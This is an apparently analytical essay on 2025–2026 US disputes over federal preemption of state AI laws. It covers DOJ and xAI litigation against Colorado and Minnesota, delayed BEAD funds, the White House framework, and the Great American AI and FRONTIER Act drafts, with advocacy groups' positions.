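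The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. Its complaint relied only on equal protection, not the Commerce Clause, and, as Cooper and colleagues noted, did not mention the act's possible effects on other states. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the act requires companies to prevent "unintentional disparate impact", meaning unintended differences in results between groups such as races or sexes. In the department's view, a developer can avoid such differences only by treating people differently because of their race or sex. The department also objected that the act exempts some systems designed to increase diversity.

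Colorado had a plausible answer to the first objection. The act requires reasonable care rather than equal results, and federal employment law has long let workers challenge practices with an unjustified disparate impact. The exemption for diversity was easier to attack because it appears to permit some deliberate distinctions by race or sex. No court has ruled on either point in this case.

Carson had criticized the Commerce Clause argument, which the department then did not use in its first case. Its lawyers may have shared his doubts, but other explanations are just as likely. xAI was already making the Commerce Clause argument, and the equal protection claim suited the administration's wider campaign against diversity programs. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon accused states like Colorado of promoting "a radical, far left worldview".

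Enforcement stopped before any judge considered the merits. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might replace the act. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung then barred penalties and investigations for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Colorado lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement with more emphasis on disclosure and sent it to Governor Jared Polis, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

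This was a practical success for the administration, though it is hard to say how much the order contributed. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act in 2024, Weiser had also criticized it, and lawmakers had already postponed it. The lawsuit gave them another reason to do what many of them already wanted. Even so, Carson assumed that states would fight when he forecast a "brick wall", and Colorado agreed to a pause within weeks.

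### Minnesota and the limits of federal support

Minnesota was less willing to retreat. In May 2026, its legislature passed a ban on AI "nudification", the creation of fake nude images of real people, with only one lawmaker voting against it. The law allows fines of up to $500,000 per violation against companies whose tools make such images. xAI sued on July 29, three days before the law took effect, arguing mainly that it violated the First Amendment.

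A federal judge refused to issue a temporary restraining order on July 31, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The Justice Department then filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party. The department cited Trump's order and warned against state measures that "hinder American national and economic security", according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It also argued that Minnesota's definition of intimate body parts is broader than the federal one and could cover a fake image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

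That last point about how the state drafted its law is serious, and some free-speech groups also thought the language went too far. But the case was an awkward one for the administration to choose, because the order itself says that a national framework should protect children, and xAI's Grok had generated an estimated 23,000 sexualized images of children in 11 days, according to a study Minnesota cited.

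On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank left the law in force while the case continues. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that he found xAI had not shown irreparable harm and had waited too long to sue. Klasfeld's *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (2026) called the ruling a defeat for the Justice Department as well. That defeat was limited because the department had not explicitly asked for an injunction, as Gizmodo pointed out, and Frank put off the First Amendment question.

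xAI brought a third case on its own in December 2025, challenging California's law on disclosing AI training data. A court declined to block the law, and the company appealed. Judges have now denied xAI's requests for preliminary relief in two states, while in Colorado the parties agreed to a pause. These results fit Carson's forecast better than the administration's hopes, but they don't confirm it. No court is known to have ruled on the Commerce Clause theory in a case the Justice Department brought or joined. The department also isn't known to have filed its own suit against any state over an AI law.

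### The missing list and the delayed money

The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline for publishing a list of onerous state laws. It still had not published the list by April 29, according to Cooper and colleagues, and there is no sign that it has since. Without the list, the department has no basis under the order for declaring a particular state ineligible for non-deployment funds, and the FCC's 90-day period has not begun.

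The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs BEAD, also put off its guidance on the leftover money. NTIA head Arielle Roth told the House hearing in June that the guidance would come "this summer" and that there was "no final decision" on the AI condition. *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (Neenan, 2026) reported that NTIA allowed states on September 3 to spend some of the money on another round of network building. A day later, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the rest of the guidance would not come soon.

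By the end of September, states were still waiting for their BEAD non-deployment funds. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that a group of senators, including Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, pressed the agency to act. No state is known to have lost BEAD money because of an AI law, but the delay has kept billions of dollars from all of them, including states with few AI laws or none. The delay gives Republican senators from rural states a reason to want the dispute settled, but it also leaves every legislature unsure what a new AI law might cost.

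California's main BEAD grant suggests how the threat could work if the administration carried it out. To receive $1.42 billion for building networks, the state had to accept a condition barring it from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026). The condition did not concern AI, but it resembles the agreements the order proposes for other grants. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported in November that California took the money while insisting that it still wanted to enforce its rules on net neutrality and on phone companies' duty to serve all customers. A state that badly needs the money may accept a condition it considers unlawful and contest it later.

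## The push for a single national standard

Trump presented the order's lawsuits and funding threats as a stopgap until Congress passes a "minimally burdensome national standard". In Section 8, he directed two White House advisers to draft a legislative proposal for that standard, which would preempt state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. According to the order's introduction, the national framework should also protect children, respect copyright, safeguard communities and prevent censorship.

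In April 2026, Carson accused the administration of breaking that promise. Two months later, he attacked a bipartisan House draft that offered far more federal regulation in return for preemption. It is unclear what trade, if any, ARI would accept.

### What the order exempts

The text published by the White House bars the advisers from proposing to preempt "otherwise lawful" state AI laws on child safety, on data centers and other computing infrastructure, or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The infrastructure exemption does not cover generally applicable permitting reforms. The order also allows exemptions for unspecified "other topics". Copyright is part of the promise in the introduction but is not a listed exemption, so a law like Tennessee's ELVIS Act has no guaranteed protection.

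The exemptions apply only to the proposed legislation, not to the order's sections on lawsuits, the Commerce Department's list and federal grants. The Justice Department could therefore sue a state over a child safety law that the president's proposal would have to leave alone, and the Commerce Department could list the same law. The exemptions also do not bind Congress, which can preempt more or less than the White House asks.

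### The case for one standard

On the day Trump signed the order, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) warned that fragmented state laws could deprive small businesses and startups of the tools they need to compete. TechNet, a network of technology executives, said states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, which it called "a maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements". Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter to Congress from about 40 groups, presents the argument most fully. Its signers include NetChoice, the Consumer Technology Association and Thierer of the R Street Institute.

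The letter's best point is about small companies. Much of the cost of complying with a law is the same for companies of any size, because someone has to read the law, work out whether it applies and document the answer. A large developer can spread that cost over millions of customers, but a startup can't. Fifty sets of rules could therefore protect the biggest companies from new competitors, which is the opposite of what most supporters of state AI laws want.

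The signers also argued that a few states could end up setting the rules for the whole country, which "undermines democratic accountability". They warned that the resulting costs would weaken American companies against foreign rivals. Supporters in Congress specifically name China. The letter asked only for temporary preemption while Congress wrote a lasting framework, with existing laws still in force.

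ARI's main reply is that Congress has a poor record of writing such frameworks. Carson said state lawmakers had been "a backstop for tech accountability" for two decades while Congress stalled, according to MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*. This is a good answer to the request for temporary preemption, because companies freed from state rules have less reason to help pass federal ones, and a temporary freeze could easily become a series of extensions.

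Carson's reply does not address the costs to small companies, which Haykel had acknowledged in ARI's 2025 report. It also does not answer the complaint that the strictest states set the rules for everyone, which would remain true if states could always exceed a federal minimum. ARI also does not mention China in its statements on the 2026 proposals.

The business groups offer little evidence, though. None of the three statements estimates the cost of compliance or names two state laws that a company cannot obey at the same time.

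### The White House framework of March 2026

The White House released its four-page legislative recommendations, which have no legal force, on March 20, 2026. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* quotes the main provisions, which ask Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could not regulate the development of AI models, penalize a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law, or unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be legal without it.

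The framework follows some of the order's exemptions more closely than others.

| State AI laws the order told the drafters to spare | What the framework would leave to the states |
|---|---|
| Child safety | Laws of "general applicability", including those that protect children |
| Data centers and computing infrastructure | Zoning authority over AI infrastructure |
| The state's own purchase and use of AI | Decisions about its own use, such as in policing and public education |

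Carson's first response was "This is Mad Max for the AI industry", according to MacKenzie's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*. He said companies could launch harmful products "with no accountability". That is an overstatement, because states could still enforce their ordinary laws on negligence, defective products, fraud and discrimination against AI companies under the framework. But Just Security noted that in lawsuits over suicides and violence, chatbot developers have argued that a chatbot is not a product and that they owe no duty of care to users who treat it as a therapist. If courts agree, those laws would often not apply.

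Two weeks later, Carson (2026) made a more careful case in *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities*, which tested the framework against the order's promise on five points.

Carson wanted Congress to adopt the duty of care, the central provision of the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take "reasonable measures" against harms such as sexual exploitation and addictive design. In its framework, the White House does not endorse the duty and tells Congress to avoid "ambiguous standards about permissible content, or open-ended liability". Carson concluded that the White House "seemingly" opposes the duty of care. He was right to hedge, because the passage doesn't mention the duty and Congress could write one with clear limits. But "reasonable measures" is the sort of flexible standard the White House was warning against.

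Carson's strongest point concerns state laws on children. The order directed the advisers to spare state AI laws on child safety, but the framework spares generally applicable laws that protect children, a much smaller category. A ban on child sexual abuse material would survive because it applies whatever technology produced the image, but a law written specifically for AI companions used by teenagers might not. Carson relied on the broad promise in the order's introduction. Section 8 would have supported his point better because it is an explicit instruction that the advisers appear not to have followed.

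He overstated the result when he wrote that the framework bans any child protection law that isn't generally applicable. The preemption clause targets "undue burdens", so a modest AI law, such as one requiring a chatbot to tell children that it is not human, might survive. This is uncertain because "undue burdens" has no settled meaning in federal preemption law. The phrase comes from the *Pike* balancing test, but the framework mentions no local benefits to weigh against the burdens on AI.

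Carson was right that the framework would stop states from requiring companies to test models before releasing them. He derived this from the exemption for general laws, but it follows more directly from the ban on state regulation of AI development, which the White House justified by calling development "an inherently interstate phenomenon". He compared the result to letting families sue an airline after a crash while prohibiting tests of the plane. But the framework would not prohibit anyone from testing a model. And the federal government, not the states, certifies aircraft, so the example supports a national standard with real testing requirements. The better objection is that the framework contains no such requirements.

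According to Carson, the framework favors making copyrighted works broadly available for training AI and leaves consent and payment to the courts. He argued that this pits poorly paid artists against companies that can afford years of litigation. His complaint is fair, since the framework includes a promise to respect copyright. But copyright is already mostly federal law that artists have to enforce in court, so the framework would leave them roughly where they are. They have more to lose from preemption of state laws on AI imitations of voices and faces.

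Technology companies have voluntarily pledged to pay for their data centers' electricity, and the White House wants to turn that pledge into law. Carson objected that the pledge is not binding, but that matters less if Congress makes it law. His stronger objection is that even a company that builds its own power plant adds to demand for transmission lines, fuel and land, and other customers may end up paying part of that cost. He left out the states' zoning authority, which gives communities a way to refuse a data center.

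Carson showed that the framework falls short of the order's promise to children and offers little to artists. He did not show that preemption is "the only promise" it delivers, since the framework would also impose some duties on developers, mainly concerning age checks and sexualized content aimed at minors. Nothing in the provisions he discussed supports his warning that the framework would tie lawmakers' hands "for decades," and a later Congress could repeal the law.

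### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Development covers what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe to release. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws.

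In return, the draft offers much more federal regulation than the White House did. Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes the main requirements. Companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as death or injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. Twice a year, an independent auditor would check whether each developer was following the law and had an adequate safety plan. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would license the auditors. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and imminent dangers within 24 hours, and violations could cost them up to $1 million a day.

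Obernolte and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". This is a better argument for a national standard than the one about paperwork. Residents of states with no AI law would gain protection, and state attorneys general could help enforce it. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who also supports the draft, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte.

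However, the draft would do little for the small businesses that supporters of preemption cite. An employer that buys hiring software, or a startup that builds a chatbot on another company's model, is mostly affected by laws on the use of AI, which the draft leaves to the states. The state laws it would displace include three in California, New York and Illinois that cover a handful of very large developers. Those three laws already have much in common.

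Carson said the draft would turn today's "floor on state AI legislation" into "a federal ceiling". A federal floor sets minimum rules that states may exceed, while a ceiling forbids them to go further. The draft would set a ceiling on model development. States could not require safety tests before release, as Insurance Journal reported, even if the federal audits turned out to be weak.

The ceiling would probably sit higher than what states already require, though Carson's phrase suggests otherwise. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had spoken on ARI's panel about the order, called the draft the best federal framework for advanced AI yet proposed. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) pointed out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing only a cursory safety plan. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for such plans.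 Illinois requires audits, but companies choose and pay their auditors and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them, so auditors may compete to be lenient. The draft would let CAISI set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke an auditor's license.

Bullock still concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because its preemption is too broad. He favored "one-to-one" preemption, in which federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting would replace only state rules on the same subjects. The draft goes further. Trahan's office acknowledged that it would also override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. The draft contains no equivalent federal rule on training data. Bullock added that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so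 nobody can be sure how broadly courts would interpret it.

ARI described the stakes less precisely, saying that state laws protecting artists, civil rights and children online were at risk. Those that govern how companies train their models are at risk, but many state laws on companion chatbots would be unaffected, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### The campaign against Trahan's draft

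ARI concentrated on Trahan. Bullock wrote that Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months, and that without her he would have had another Republican preemption bill with little chance in the Senate. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging her "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". It also worked with Public Citizen, Demand Progress and others to gather thousands of petitions from voters there.

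ARI began its petitions and ads before the draft was public, as it had with the defense bill in November. The measure turned out to leave the use of AI to the states, so "a ban on state AI legislation" was a poor description of it.

On June 16, about 200 state lawmakers from both parties asked Congress to reject the draft's preemption, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signers included Fiefia, the Utah Republican from ARI's 2025 press conference, and Alex Bores, a Democratic assemblymember from New York. The lawmakers said the ban could cover laws on models trained on copyrighted work or child abuse images, and laws against building discrimination into AI. They also expected technology companies to use the draft's wording to challenge state laws that Congress never meant to displace. That concern is reasonable given Bullock's analysis of the phrase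 "specifically regulating".

Their claim that the draft had no federal framework to replace state protections was wrong about catastrophic risks, for which the draft included a detailed framework. It was right about copyright, discrimination in model training and much of privacy. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, put the point more accurately when he said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

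### What ARI would accept

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It concentrates on the largest developers and drops most of the earlier draft's other subjects. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk, which is close to the one-to-one trade Bullock had suggested.

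ARI's reaction was noticeably warmer. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson said he was pleased that the sponsors had addressed some of the critics' concerns, and he credited the bill with giving the government a way to halt a model's deployment. He raised several objections to its preemption clause:

- State laws would lose force immediately, while the market of private auditors that is supposed to replace them would take years to set up.
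- Loose drafting could extend the clause from catastrophic risks to the safety of patients and consumers.
- The clause has no expiry date, unlike the three-year limit in June.

Carson also objected that developers would decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model, and ARI noted that whistleblowers had no way to report violations.

Congress could meet all three objections to the preemption clause without giving up preemption, by keeping state laws in force until the auditors are working, defining catastrophic risk more tightly and adding an expiry date. Someone who rejected preemption in principle would have had no reason to list these objections. Carson had also said in 2025 that there was "room for a debate" on preempting selected state laws. His July statement therefore suggests that ARI could accept narrow preemption in return for strong federal rules, though he never said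 so explicitly.

By September, ARI's formal position was stricter. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other groups set out the least they would expect from a federal framework:

- The government, not AI companies, sets binding safety standards.
- Independent evaluators audit advanced models, and companies cannot opt out.
- Congress establishes "a strong floor" and leaves states free to add rules of their own.

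Read literally, the last demand rules out even one-to-one preemption, because that would stop California from going further than Congress on catastrophic risk. But the same paragraph of the letter says Congress should not trade strong state laws for "weaker federal standards", which leaves open whether the signers would accept stronger ones. A joint letter also has to satisfy its least flexible signer, and the signers included the political arm of Demand Progress, whose 2025 letter had rejected preemption "as a concept". ARI may have moved toward that view after the summer's incidents with AI systems, or it may have opened a negotiation with its highest demand.

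### The Senate draft and the midterms

The letter arrived five days after Reuters reported on a Senate draft that would test ARI's position. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on the most advanced models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have a duty of care, which would require them to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. No text was public, and the senators had not agreed on who would run the safety tests.

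The power to block a release would address Carson's complaint that the FRONTIER Act lets companies make the first decision. The duty of care resembles the provision he had wanted for children in April, but it covers catastrophes instead of addictive apps and online abuse. If the government also ran or supervised the tests, the bill could meet the first two demands in ARI's letter, but it would not meet the third. The letter does not mention the Senate draft by name, and ARI is not known to have said whether it would oppose a bill that met two of its three demands.

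The group has not had to decide, because the Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety stalled. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Maria Cantwell raised concerns about the talks in September, and by the end of the month they were at a standstill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and January. Cantwell then published her own framework for catastrophic risks.

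Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. The election strengthens ARI's position because the party more willing to defend state AI laws will decide which bills reach a vote. It also gives Republicans a reason to reach a deal before January.

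Trump has wanted preemption since at least 2025, and a federal law that sets only a minimum standard for states would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Unless he changes his mind, ARI will probably face the same choice in the new Congress between strong federal rules with some preemption and state laws with no federal standard above them.
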